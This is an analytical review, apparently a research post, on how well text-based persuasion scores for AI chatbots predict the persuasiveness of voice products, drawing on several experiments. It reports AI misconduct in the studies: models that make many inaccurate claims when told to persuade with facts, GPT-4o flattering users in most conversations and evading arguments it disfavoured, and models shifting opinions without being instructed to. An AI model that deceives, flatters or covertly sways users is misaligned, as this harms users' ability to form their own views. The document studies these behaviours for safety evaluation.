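A developer who wants to apply a text score to a voice product has to show that speech and text are almost equally persuasive. Failing to find a significant difference is not enough, because a tiny experiment would nearly always fail to find one. The developer would have to choose the largest acceptable difference in advance and show that the true difference is smaller. If that limit is 2 points either way and the true effects are identical, the experiment needs about 1,710 people per group, slightly more than it would need to detect a 2-point difference.

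Recruiting this many people is feasible. At the rates Moore and colleagues paid, 1,570 people in audio and as many in text would cost about $9,800 in payments, before platform fees and the cost of running the model. Hackenburg and colleagues have already run text experiments many times larger. Researchers could also recruit fewer people by having each person hold one typed and one spoken conversation on different topics, in random order, much as Wittenberg and colleagues showed each person several messages in different formats. But someone who has just argued with a chatbot may be warier the second time, so researchers should also analyse the first conversations alone.

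### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A fair comparison needs the same model in text and in voice, with the same instructions, topics, opinion questions and control group. Both versions should also present the same arguments, which is easy with a recording but difficult in a conversation, because the model's replies depend on what the participant says.

A cascaded system comes closest to keeping the words the same in speech and text. One language model can write every reply, and researchers can randomly assign participants to read the replies or hear a synthetic voice read them out. The words will still diverge as people respond differently, but that divergence is itself an effect of speech. A speech-to-speech model doesn't give researchers this control over the words. They can still compare it with its text version, but they would be measuring the whole change from one product to another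 and couldn't say how much of a gap came from tone and how much from wording. The whole change matters for a safety rating, while separating tone from wording helps a developer who wants to know what to fix.

Switching from text to voice also changes two things at once, because the user listens instead of reading and speaks instead of typing. People may find it harder to compose an objection aloud than to type one, or they may defend a view more stubbornly after hearing themselves state it. An experiment could separate the two changes with four groups, one for each combination of the user typing or speaking and the model writing or speaking. It would need more people than a two-group comparison, especially to test whether one change alters the effect of the other.

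Experiments also need to vary the voice, because a result from one voice might generalise badly, as Chaiken and Eagly's likable and unlikable speakers show. Voorveld and colleagues found that prosody could change the result even when the speaker was software. Whether to show a transcript should depend on whether the product's users normally see one. Hiding a transcript they normally see would make the test less realistic, while adding one would give participants help that users lack.

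Dropout can undo random assignment. Frantzi and colleagues lost about 29% of the people who had passed their first attention check, and attributed most of the losses to technical difficulties. Microphone problems would remove few people from a text group. If the voice group loses everyone with an old laptop or a noisy home, the remaining participants are no longer comparable with the text group. Researchers can reduce this problem by checking everyone's microphone before assigning them to a group, and by asking people who drop out for their final opinion.

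Rules for removing careless participants can cause a similar problem. Moore and colleagues excluded people whose replies took less than five seconds on average, or were shorter than ten characters. Short, quick answers are normal in speech, so a rule that suits typing could remove attentive speakers.

The hardest choice is whether to give the spoken and typed conversations the same number of minutes or the same number of words. Suppose each conversation lasts ten minutes, and the user spends half of that reading or listening to the AI. At 240 words a minute, a reader gets 1,200 words from the AI, while a listener at 150 words a minute gets 750. Suppose also that persuasion rises in proportion to the number of words, and that each word is 20% more persuasive when spoken. Speech would then be 25% less persuasive than text over the same time, but 20% more persuasive over the same number of words.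 These figures are invented, and the real relationship is unlikely to be so simple.

| | Words in text | Words in voice | Text effect (points) | Voice effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of words | 1,200 | 1,200 | 8 | 9.6 |
| Same number of minutes | 1,200 | 750 | 8 | 6 |

Voice is more persuasive than text when the words are matched, but less persuasive when the minutes are matched. Both results are valid because the comparisons measure different things. Matching on words tests whether an argument is more persuasive when people hear it than when they read it, which is what a psychologist would want to know. Matching on minutes tests how much a product persuades someone in a given amount of time, which is closer to what a developer needs.

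The published experiments differ in what they kept the same between speech and text. Chaiken and Eagly gave readers and listeners the same words, and Wittenberg and colleagues did so as nearly as a transcript allows. Moore and colleagues fixed the number of turns, which does not equalize either words or time. Their audio participants took a median of 12 minutes 13 seconds to complete the study, about three minutes longer than people in the text groups.

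Real users decide how long a conversation lasts. Someone may talk to a voice assistant for half an hour while cooking but use a text chatbot for two minutes, and an experiment that matched the two conversations on words or minutes would hide that difference. A developer could let participants stop whenever they liked and record how long they stayed, as long as it also ran a fixed-length version to explain the result. It could also study the effect of length without voice, by making a text chatbot write as briefly and as slowly as a person talks.

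## Text chatbots held to human speed and length

In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues made a text chatbot reply as slowly and as briefly as a person typing, and its persuasion effect fell by about 4 points. They attribute the drop to the chatbot fitting fewer facts into a conversation. Speech also limits how many words an AI can deliver in a minute, so this is the strongest evidence that text scores overstate how persuasive a voice product would be. But people talk about four times as fast as the people in that experiment typed, so the chatbot worked under much tighter limits than speech would impose.

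### Persuading people with many facts

The idea that AI persuades people through the amount of information it gives them comes from the team's 2025 study of 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants exchanged two to ten messages with a model that was trying to change their minds, in conversations that averaged nine minutes.

Some participants read a 200-word message from the model instead. Hackenburg and colleagues found that GPT-4o's message moved opinion by 6.1 points, to which a conversation added the 2.94 points mentioned earlier. For GPT-4.5, a larger model, the message was worth 6.9 points and the conversation added 3.60. (They describe GPT-4o's gain as 41%, but 2.94 is 48% of 6.1.)

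A single short message therefore had about two-thirds of the effect of a whole conversation. The message would take 80 seconds to read aloud at 150 words a minute. If listeners respond roughly as readers do, a voice product has time to deliver the most persuasive part of its argument.

The researchers also randomly assigned the model one of eight strategies in each conversation. Telling it to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the other person's views before arguing, did worse than that basic instruction, although human canvassers have used it successfully in spoken conversations.

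To find out why facts helped, Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to count the checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations and compared a sample of its counts with those of professional fact-checkers. Across the eight strategies, each extra claim per conversation was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion effects across all experimental conditions, and 75% among models that their developers had trained for conversation.

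The link between the number of claims and persuasion is less certain than those percentages suggest. The correlation across strategies was 0.76, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.99. The researchers also randomised the strategies but not the number of claims, so the experiment can't separate the effect of making more claims from other effects of a strategy. For example, a model told to use evidence may also have sounded more expert.

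### More claims, more errors

The same instruction made the models less accurate. With it, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. Hackenburg and colleagues also looked at the combinations of model, training and instructions that they predicted would be most persuasive. These moved opinion by 15.9 points and made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7%, or roughly six or seven, were inaccurate. The average conversation had 5.6 claims, of which 16.0%, or about one, were inaccurate.

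The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims, not the reason people changed their minds. When told to invent information, one model made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. A voice product with time for fewer facts might therefore mislead people less often in each conversation, even if it persuades them nearly as well.

Listeners usually have no text to check, but having text may not help them much in spotting false claims. In the 2026 experiments, which used text chat, participants' suspicion that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05).

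### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues suspected in 2025 that a model's ability to produce facts almost instantly would let it beat even elite human persuaders. Their 2026 experiments tested this in 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders were crowd workers, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, debaters who had competed at world championships, and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The debaters chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised for about an hour and a half, and competed for £1,000 bonuses.

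The AI was more persuasive than every group. In the first experiment, it moved opinion by 6.0 points more than the debaters did. The 4.6-point lead given earlier pools several experiments. The canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, moved opinion by 6.9 points, but the AI moved it by 5.9 points more than they did. Among people who initially opposed the position being argued, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human.

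*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies of older models, from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7, and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. OpenAI found in 2024 that GPT-4o's voice was no more persuasive than human speakers, but this can't be attributed to the voice alone, because text models of that period did not reliably beat humans either.

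### Slowing the AI down

In their second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close the gap between the debaters and the AI. They gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, review their past results and see what the AI would have said at important moments. In some conversations, they also limited the AI to the debaters' message length and speed from the first experiment.

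Setting the speed was easy, because the software could simply hold each reply back. The length was harder, since models told to write about 51 words often overshot or undershot. The researchers reset the target every day so that each model's average would end up where they wanted it:

new target = (E − p × M) ÷ (1 − p)

E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far and p is the share of the planned conversations already collected. If a model had averaged 60 words halfway through, its target for the rest would be (51 − 0.5 × 60) ÷ 0.5 = 42 words. Individual messages could still be much longer or shorter than a debater's.

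| | Words per message | Delay (seconds) | Effect relative to unrestricted AI (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | 0 |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | −4.2 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | −4.1 |
| Uncoached debaters (first experiment) | 54 | 95 | −6.0 |

The restricted AI and the coached debaters were almost equally persuasive. With 1,396 and 1,081 conversations and a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error on the difference would be about 1.6 points, or somewhat more because each debater held many conversations. A large difference is therefore unlikely.

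The number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the restricted AI about 12 points lower both for the strength of its arguments and for how much they learned from it. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only about half as much. This supports the researchers' explanation, because a loss of information should mostly affect how informative the AI seems.

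Hackenburg and colleagues compared 13 groups of human and AI persuaders and found that the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion effect between groups. Once they adjusted for the number of claims, the AI's advantage over humans was close to zero.

The restricted AI was still highly persuasive, however. The unrestricted AI's effect averaged 13.9 points across the two experiments, so a loss of 4.2 leaves about 9.7, or 70%. The restricted AI's messages were less than a fifth as long, so its persuasive effect fell much less than its message length.

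The experiment changed speed and length together, so it can't show which one mattered. A minute and a half of silence might weaken an argument by letting people think of objections or lose interest, even if the message that follows is long. A voice product gives shorter replies without that delay, so it would avoid any part of the 4.2-point loss that the delay caused.

### Typing speed is not speaking speed

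The "human speed" in the experiment was typing speed. A chatbot that sends 55 words after a 92-second delay produces about 36 words a minute, which is reasonable for someone composing an argument at a keyboard but would be very slow in spoken conversation.

The arithmetic below compares text with speech over a ten-minute exchange. It uses the same reading and speaking speeds as before, 240 and 150 words a minute, and assumes the user takes 30 seconds to answer each time. These are round figures for illustration, not measurements from the experiments.

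A 250-word reply takes about 63 seconds to read and 100 seconds to hear. With the user's 30 seconds, one exchange takes about 93 seconds in text and 130 in speech. The last row applies the experiment's 92-second delay to a 55-word typed reply.

| | Words per reply | Exchanges in ten minutes | Total words from the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed, long replies | 250 | 6.5 | 1,620 |
| Spoken, long replies | 250 | 4.6 | 1,150 |
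| Spoken, short replies | 55 | 11.5 | 630 |
| Typed, with the experiment's restrictions | 55 | 4.4 | 240 |

If the AI speaks the same long replies, the user hears 29% fewer words than a reader would see, or 61% fewer with short replies, which suit conversation better. The experiment's restrictions cut the number of words by 85%. A voice product would therefore fall between the unrestricted and the restricted chatbot, and the pace and length of speech alone would probably cause less than the 4.2-point loss.

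How much less a voice product would lose depends on how persuasion rises with the number of claims. At the 2025 estimate of 0.30 points per claim, the restricted AI should have lost 7.5 points by making 25 fewer claims, but it lost 4.2. This suggests that each additional claim adds less than the one before. If each halving of the number of claims instead lowers persuasion by the same number of points, that number is about 2.6, because going from 37 claims to 12 is about 1.6 halvings.

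On that basis, speaking the long replies would lower persuasion by about 1.3 points. Speaking the short replies would lower it only slightly more, by about 1.4 points, because an AI that has to be brief uses fewer words for each fact. If both versions in the experiment had the typical six exchanges, the unrestricted AI made one claim every 48 words and the restricted AI made one every 28.

These estimates assume that the missing claims account for the whole loss, and they leave out everything else about a voice. But they show that a text score might need only a small correction because speech delivers words more slowly. Detecting a 1.3-point gap between voice and text would take about 3,700 people in each group, under the same assumptions as the earlier sample sizes.

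Speech would also speed up the human persuaders. Typing held the debaters to about 34 words a minute, and the software slowed them further by preventing them from pasting prepared text or composing a reply while they waited. On the telephone they could speak at 150 words a minute, as fast as the AI. The AI's lead over humans could therefore shrink or disappear in speech, even if the AI persuaded each listener almost as much as it did in text.

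### Whether a spoken argument needs so many facts

Other researchers did not find the same benefit from facts. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran two experiments with 19,145 people on the US minimum wage and on college tuition for illegal immigrants. They gave chatbots either a plain instruction to persuade or the information instruction that had worked best in 2025. Overall, the information instruction made no difference to how persuasive the chatbots were.

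The result varied by model. In the second experiment, GPT-5 shifted the share of people on its side by 20.4 percentage points with the plain instruction but by only 11.0 with the information instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.5's shift rose from 17.4 points to 20.3. Claude's gain could easily be chance, but OpenAI's models were less persuasive with the information instruction in both experiments. This contradicts the 2025 results, in which GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were most persuasive with that instruction.

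Chen and colleagues then had a language model rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten persuasion strategies. The use of named sources and numbers had almost no relationship with how far people's views shifted. Calls to action, such as urging someone to ring their state representative that week, had the strongest relationship. A call to action takes a few seconds to say, so a voice product could use it as easily as a text chatbot. But the ratings do not prove that calls to action cause persuasion, since a chatbot may suggest them mainly to people whose views are already changing. The ratings also measure how prominent the evidence was rather than the number of claims.

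The chatbots in these experiments wrote much less than the ones in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, typically 614 words over the whole conversation in the first experiment and 757 in the second. A voice could say all of that in four or five minutes, leaving half of a ten-minute call for the user. Switching to speech would not force a chatbot this brief to leave anything out, so the words-per-minute limit mainly affects models that persuade by writing a lot of text.

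Hackenburg and colleagues also told every model in the 2026 speed experiment to rely on information, the kind of persuasion most likely to suffer from short replies. A model that told a story or appealed to someone's values might have lost less. A voice product could use tone, which the restricted chatbot lacked, to make up for some of the missing facts, and experiments on vocal delivery test whether that works. Participants rated the restricted chatbot as more human than the unrestricted version, by 7.5 points, presumably because people also type slowly and write short messages. A synthetic voice might instead seem less human.

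A voice assistant can also talk while showing its evidence on the screen, which gives the user the spoken delivery without losing the detail. Neither the restricted nor the unrestricted text score is an obvious guide to such a product, because participants in the text experiments never heard a voice while reading a page of evidence, and each could distract from or reinforce the other.

### Donations to charity

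People's opinion ratings can change without their behaviour changing, so Hackenburg and colleagues also measured whether people gave money. They paid 2,888 participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, each person had a typed conversation with Claude Opus 4.6, a professional canvasser, or an AI that discussed an unrelated topic. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years.

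Claude raised the average donation 21.3 pence above the control group's, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. More people donated after talking to Claude, and those who did gave more. The researchers had told Claude to explain what a donation achieves, so information probably helped too.

Donations are better evidence of real influence than a rating on a screen, although giving away part of an unexpected pound is easier than signing up to a monthly payment. They have the same limit as the opinion results as evidence about voice, because canvassers usually speak to people and here they had to type. Both the canvassers and Claude might have raised more by telephone.

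The donations also show that a score for changing opinions may not predict what people do. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work that found AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour were unrelated, and that information-dense conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action. Even if a developer could convert a text score for opinions into a voice score, it would need separate evidence about purchases, donations or votes.

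### How long the effects of text chat last

In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained a month after people had talked to it. In the longer follow-up to the 2026 experiments, the AI's effect was still detectable, but the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The difference in donations had disappeared when the researchers gave people another £1 four and a half months later.

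GPT-4o's typed conversations kept far more of their effect after a month than its spoken conversations in OpenAI's test kept after a week. But OpenAI asked about party preference rather than individual policies, so speech may not be the cause of the difference.

The text experiments don't support the idea that persuasion fades faster in speech. The idea is plausible, because psychologists have found that opinions tend to last longer when people have thought carefully about the arguments, and a live conversation leaves little time to do so. Hackenburg and colleagues expected the AI's effect to fade sooner than that of the slower humans, since its long, rapid messages might leave people less opportunity to question its claims. Instead, the AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did.

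An effect of 1.9 points after several months is small, but a voice assistant that raised the same subject each week could renew the effect before it faded. The researchers list repeated conversations as a question for future work.

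## A spoken conversation with GPT-4o about feminism

In 2026, Frantzi and colleagues had GPT-4o talk aloud with people in the UK about whether feminism has gone too far. Opinions moved towards whichever side the researchers gave the model, and they also moved when it had no assigned side. The experiment shows that an AI can persuade people in live speech. It had no text group, so it can't show whether speech made GPT-4o more or less persuasive.

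### How the experiment worked

The 616 people in the final sample first answered a question about feminism by choosing a number from 0, if they thought it had not gone far enough, to 10, if they thought it had gone too far. Two other questions, about social media and climate change, made the purpose of the study less obvious.

The researchers then randomly assigned people to four groups, three of which talked to GPT-4o for about ten minutes. For one group, they told the model that it supported the view that feminism has not gone far enough, and for another, that feminism has gone too far. In both cases they asked it to "maintain your stance, if tenable". This is much weaker than an instruction to persuade, and it allowed the model to give way. For the third group, which Frantzi and colleagues call non-directive, they told the model only that the other person wanted to discuss the question.

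The control group recorded their own views on feminism without talking to an AI. This controls for the effect of simply thinking about feminism on people's answers better than the neutral chat in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments does, but it controls less well for the effect of having a friendly conversation with a machine.

### The system behind the voice

OpenAI's 2024 test used GPT-4o's own audio, but Frantzi and colleagues used GPT-4o as the text model in a cascaded voice system. According to their appendix, Deepgram's speech recogniser, Nova 3, transcribed the participant's speech, GPT-4o wrote a reply, and a separate speech model, GPT-4o mini TTS, read it aloud. GPT-4o therefore received participants' words but not their tone of voice.

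Every participant heard the same voice, with the software's default instruction to speak in a cheerful, positive tone. The choice of voice therefore can't explain the differences between the three AI groups, although a cheerful voice may suit one argument better than another.

Participants could interrupt the AI, but its voice stopped after the software detected just 0.2 seconds of speech, so even a murmured "mhmm" could cut it off. Frantzi and colleagues call the conversations full-duplex because audio could travel in both directions at once. However, the software's settings controlled when the AI started and stopped talking, whereas GPT-Live controls this itself.

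The researchers also capped each reply at 125 tokens (the word fragments that language models produce), which is roughly 95 words, or a little under 40 seconds of speech. GPT-4o therefore had to argue in short spoken turns, as a voice product normally would. The cap is about a third of the length of the unrestricted chatbot's replies in Hackenburg and colleagues' speed experiment and nearly twice the length of the restricted chatbot's.

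### How far opinions moved

A negative number means that people moved towards "not far enough", the more feminist answer, and a positive number means that they moved towards "too far". A result of −0.96 is therefore a success for a model arguing that feminism has not gone far enough.

| Model's assigned stance | Average change | Change minus control group's | Regression estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
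| Not far enough | −1.13 | −0.91 | −0.96 | −1.29 to −0.64 |
| Too far | +0.18 | +0.40 | +0.38 | +0.14 to +0.62 |
| None | −0.54 | −0.32 | −0.37 | −0.66 to −0.09 |
| Control group (no AI) | −0.22 | | | |

The study's main results are the regression estimates, which adjust for people's opening answers and apply to someone who started at the midpoint of the scale. Converted to a 100-point scale, they are 9.6, 3.8 and 3.7 points.

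The control group matters most for the "too far" result, because people in the "too far" group moved only 0.18 points toward that view, while the control group drifted 0.22 points away from it. More than half of the persuasion effect therefore comes from the AI preventing a drift that would probably have happened otherwise.

GPT-4o was about two and a half times as persuasive when it argued that feminism has not gone far enough. The two effects differ by 0.58 points, and the published standard errors are small enough that chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

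The effect also depended on people's initial opinions. According to the regression, the "not far enough" model moved someone who began at 8 by about 1.7 points and someone who began at 2 by 0.2. People who already agreed had less room to move, but the pattern remained when the researchers excluded those with extreme opinions. A model that told people what they wanted to hear would have moved the two sides' opinions further apart.

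### Persuasion without an instruction to persuade

The non-directive condition, in which GPT-4o had no assigned stance, is the most relevant to ordinary use. People who ask a voice assistant about a political question usually haven't asked it to change their minds, and no campaign has written its instructions. Even in this condition, GPT-4o moved opinion about as far as it did when told to support the "too far" side.

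Most persuasion tests would miss this. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) criticises earlier research on models' persuasive strategies for focusing on explicit instructions to persuade and overlooking everyday conversations. Testing a model with such instructions shows what a campaign could do with it, but seeing what the product does by default requires conversations without them. Opposing campaigns may partly cancel each other out, but a default lean pushes every user who raises the subject in the same direction.

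Text chatbots have the same tendency, so it does not come from speech. For *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) recruited 935 registered US voters, most of whom discussed the policies of Joe Biden and Donald Trump with one of three language models. The researchers did not ask the models to persuade anyone, but Biden's lead among participants grew from 0.7% to 4.6% after five exchanges. Nearly 20% of initial Trump supporters became less supportive of him, while Biden supporters showed no significant change.

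Newer models also shift opinions without being told to persuade. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each had a typed conversation with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters of them discussed public policy and the rest discussed travel. The policy conversations changed people's views significantly more than the travel conversations did, but the changes were modest compared with those in experiments where models are told to persuade.

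A shift of this kind isn't necessarily harmful. Hewitt and colleagues compared their results with earlier deliberative polls, in which citizens read balanced material, question experts and discuss policies. The AI conversations tended to move average opinion in the same direction as the polls had. GPT-4o may likewise have given people facts about feminism that would have moved them in any good discussion. Frantzi and colleagues have no such benchmark, so they can't tell whether GPT-4o influenced people fairly.

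The true non-directive effect could also be trivial, since its interval runs from 0.9 to 6.6 points on a 100-point scale. Some participants may have become less willing to criticise feminism after a pleasant conversation with a partner who seemed to support it, without changing their minds.

### What GPT-4o argued and how it handled people

Frantzi and colleagues separate the content of the model's arguments from its manner, or how it kept the conversation comfortable. They used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to check all 452 transcripts for each technique. Evidence meant any fact, statistic or example the participant had not mentioned. Hedging meant cautious or softened language, and pivoting meant changing the subject to avoid an argument.

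| Share of conversations | Not far enough | No stance | Too far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 98% | 73% | 88% |
| Addressed the person's own reasons | 85% | 74% | 52% |
| Hedging | 66% | 56% | 89% |
| Pivoting | 21% | 27% | 55% |

GPT-4o was more evasive when it was assigned to argue that feminism has gone too far, especially with people who disagreed. In those conversations, it addressed the reasons given by 92% of the people who agreed with that view but only 25% of those who did not. When it argued that feminism has not gone far enough, it addressed the reasons given by 83% of the people who disagreed.

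Frantzi and colleagues suspect that the "too far" stance conflicted with a lean GPT-4o acquired in training. This fits the non-directive result, in which opinion moved the other way without any instruction. They also acknowledge that widely accepted arguments for the "too far" side may be harder to find. Testing several topics, including some on which the model's default lean is conservative, would help separate these explanations.

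The evidence figures alone don't explain the opinion changes. Conversations with no assigned stance contained evidence least often, yet they changed opinions about as much as the "too far" conversations. The coding also records only whether any evidence appeared, so a conversation with one statistic counts the same as one with twenty. It therefore can't test Hackenburg and colleagues' theory that AI persuades through information density.

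Evidence was also one of the hardest techniques to code reliably. The researchers checked Gemini's coding against that of two humans on 19 transcripts. For evidence, it differed from one human's coding in three transcripts (16%) and from the other's in four (21%). The gap between 98% and 88% is smaller than either disagreement rate, so it only weakly suggests that the two sides differed in content. The differences in pivoting and in addressing people's reasons are much larger.

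### How persuasive the AI felt

GPT-4o flattered and accommodated people in 98% of conversations when it had no assigned stance and in 87% when assigned either stance. Frantzi and colleagues call this sycophancy. They counted a conversation as sycophantic if it had at least two of several signs, such as GPT-4o praising the person's points five or more times, or softening or dropping a challenge when the person resisted.

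People in sycophantic conversations rated the AI as more persuasive, by 1.7 points on a scale from 0 to 10. They also felt better about the conversation and thought the AI's arguments were closer to their own beliefs. But sycophancy had no detectable link with how far their opinions moved (an estimated −0.05 points, with a standard error of 0.25).

This result is observational because the researchers did not randomly assign people to a flattering or a blunt AI. Someone who agrees with the AI may receive more praise from it and also find it more persuasive, without the praise having any effect. Sycophancy was also so common that there was little to compare it with. The percentages imply that only about 40 of the 452 conversations were not sycophantic, and three of those came from the non-directive group. The true difference in opinion could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to +0.4 points,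 a range that includes effects as large as the whole non-directive shift.

The analysis might also miss a real effect. It appears to estimate a single link between sycophancy and people's position on the feminism scale, but persuasion moves the "not far enough" group down the scale and the "too far" group up. If sycophancy made both models half a point more persuasive, the two changes would largely cancel out.

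Comparing the randomly assigned groups gives better evidence that people misjudge how much an AI has persuaded them. Participants rated the three versions of GPT-4o as similarly persuasive, with no significant difference, even though one version moved opinion two and a half times as far as the others. This comparison doesn't depend on how Gemini coded the transcripts.

Text experiments have found similar gaps between how people rate a chatbot and how much it changes their views. Hewitt and colleagues' participants rated GPT-5 lower than most of the other models on qualities such as how compelling and enjoyable it was, but the models' effects on opinion barely differed. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports no significant difference in how likeable and convincing participants found two chatbots, only one of which was designed to shift their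 moral judgments. Hölbling and colleagues warn that ratings of a message's effectiveness may overestimate how much it persuades people.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) did assign sycophancy at random. Their 1,500 participants made decisions on subjects such as investing and charitable giving, some after a typed chat with an AI and some without one. The ordinary AI was already flattering and gave people more arguments for their initial leaning than against it, yet it moved them away from that leaning by 0.22 standard deviations. A version instructed to be more sycophantic had a weaker effect, not significantly different from having no chat. Sycophancy did influence people's choices, so Frantzi and colleagues' null result does not prove that it never does.

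The two studies also differ on whether people like being flattered. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic AI less useful and less enjoyable. Existing models may already flatter people about as much as they want, so a conversation feels false with more flattery and cold with less.

Disagreement may be more persuasive than agreement. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports a text experiment with 83 people. After talking to a chatbot that always disagreed with them, 59% changed their opinion, compared with 33% for a chatbot that reinforced their view and 31% for a balanced one. Only the difference between the disagreeing and balanced chatbots was statistically significant.

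Developers can't rely on user ratings in place of measuring opinion before and after a conversation. A warm voice might raise the ratings without persuading anyone, or persuade people who say afterwards that they were unimpressed.

### Comparing the result with text

Frantzi and colleagues conclude that the persuasive effects found in text research persist in voice. Their data support the claim that the effects still exist, but not that they are the same size. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, typed conversations with GPT-4o moved opinion on UK political issues by roughly 9 to 10 points on a 100-point scale. By comparison, speech looks about as persuasive as text based on the 9.6 points for "not far enough", but less than half as persuasive based on the 3.8 points for "too far".

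Neither comparison isolates the effect of voice. Hackenburg and colleagues averaged over hundreds of issues, told the model to persuade and used a different control group. Frantzi and colleagues didn't tell GPT-4o to persuade, and it might have changed people's views more in speech if they had.

Adding a text group of the same size would have helped only if the effect of speech was large. With about 150 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect a difference between speech and text only if it was at least about 6 points. This estimate uses the standard deviation of opinion changes in the "not far enough" group, which was 18.4 points, slightly below the 20 assumed in the earlier sample-size calculations.

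Dropout is a smaller concern. If people who disliked the "too far" model had hung up, those who remained would have been easier for it to persuade. The "too far" group was the smallest, with 137 people compared with 164 in the control group. But fewer than 60 of the 254 people who dropped out had talked to the AI, so most could not have been reacting to its opinions. The four groups also had similar views at the start.

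The results come from one topic and one model, which OpenAI has since retired. Feminism may be an unusual topic because some people hesitate to criticise it openly. Hewitt and colleagues' results suggest that newer text models differ little in how much they persuade people when given no instruction, but this may not be true of newer voice models, which may detect the user's tone and control their own.

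Frantzi and colleagues measured opinions immediately after the conversation and not again. They suggest that daily conversations could have a substantial cumulative effect. That would require each shift to last until the next conversation. In OpenAI's test of GPT-4o's own voice, most of the effect had gone within a week.

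## AI phone calls and the effect of how a voice sounds

In mid-2025, researchers at Brigham Young University and Purdue University had an AI phone about 4,300 Americans and argue with them about government spending. The AI used a male voice for some calls and a female voice for others. The voice's gender did not meaningfully affect how far people changed their minds, according to *Researchers used AI phone calls* (Dolan, 2026), a news report on the study. But other experiments suggest that listeners do respond to how confident a speaker sounds.

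### One script, two kinds of voice

The researchers, led by the political scientist Ethan Busby, wanted to know why women often seem less persuasive than men in political conversations. One explanation is that listeners expect men to know about subjects such as defence and women about subjects such as welfare, and give speakers less authority on subjects that don't match their gender. Psychologists call this role congruity theory. Another explanation is that men and women argue differently, in both word choice and prosody. Human conversations mix these causes, and Dolan notes that even trained actors struggle to suppress their speech habits in live conversation.

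Researchers can change an AI caller's voice and keep everything else the same. *The Sound of Persuasion*, the research group's summary of the project, says that every caller had the same prompt and a randomly assigned male or female voice. A Russian newspaper report, Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), adds that the callers were cascaded systems with GPT-4o as the text model. GPT-4o had the same instructions with either voice, so there is no reason to expect its arguments to be more tentative when the voice was female.

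The conversations could still diverge. If people interrupt a female voice more often, for example, GPT-4o receives different replies and may choose different arguments. The voice would have caused that difference, but the two sets of calls would no longer contain the same arguments.

Before the calls, participants answered the same three questions about defence spending and aid to the poor: whether the spending does more harm than good, whether it should rise or fall, and whether it makes democracy stronger. The researchers combined the answers into one score for each topic. They grouped people by gender and party before randomising, so that each condition had a similar mix. Half the participants then discussed defence and half discussed aid.

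Each call lasted two to three minutes. The AI asked for the person's opinion and then gave several arguments for the opposite view. Participants knew in advance that they would be talking to an AI, although the caller did not introduce itself as one.

### What the calls changed

Век reports that people moved towards the AI's side on average, but gives no figure. It describes a comparison of answers before and after the call and mentions no control group. Without a control group, the average shift could exaggerate how persuasive the calls were, because the AI always argued against the person's starting opinion.

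Survey answers are partly random. Someone who rates their support for defence spending at 80 today might say 74 tomorrow. People who give unusually high or low answers tend to answer closer to the average the next time, which is called regression to the mean. If an AI argues against everyone's first answer, this drift looks like persuasion.

Suppose the average opinion is 50 on a 100-point scale, people start an average of 25 points away from it, and two answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.8 when nothing happens in between. The expected drift towards the middle is:

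(1 − 0.8) × 25 = 5 points

An AI that persuaded nobody would then seem to move people by 5 points. The drift would be smaller if people remembered their first answers. A control group would drift in the same way, so subtracting its change would remove the drift from the result.

The null result for voice gender is better supported than any claim about how persuasive the calls were overall, because the male-voice and female-voice groups should drift equally.

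People changed their views on defence more than their views on aid to the poor. They may have held weaker opinions about defence, or GPT-4o may have had better arguments about it. Their answers about defence may also have been less stable, in which case they would have shifted more even if the calls were no more persuasive. Two issues are too few to show which kinds of subject an AI caller is more persuasive about.

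Women also tended to change their views more than men did. Researchers can't randomly assign a listener's gender, and women in the sample may have differed from men in other ways, such as how firmly they held their opinions.

The experiment compared voices only with other voices, so it can't show whether text from GPT-4o would have persuaded the same people more or less than its speech did.

### How much the null result rules out

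If the researchers split 4,300 people evenly between male and female voices, and individual changes had a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error for the difference would be:

1.96 × 20 × √(2 ÷ 2,150) ≈ 1.2 points

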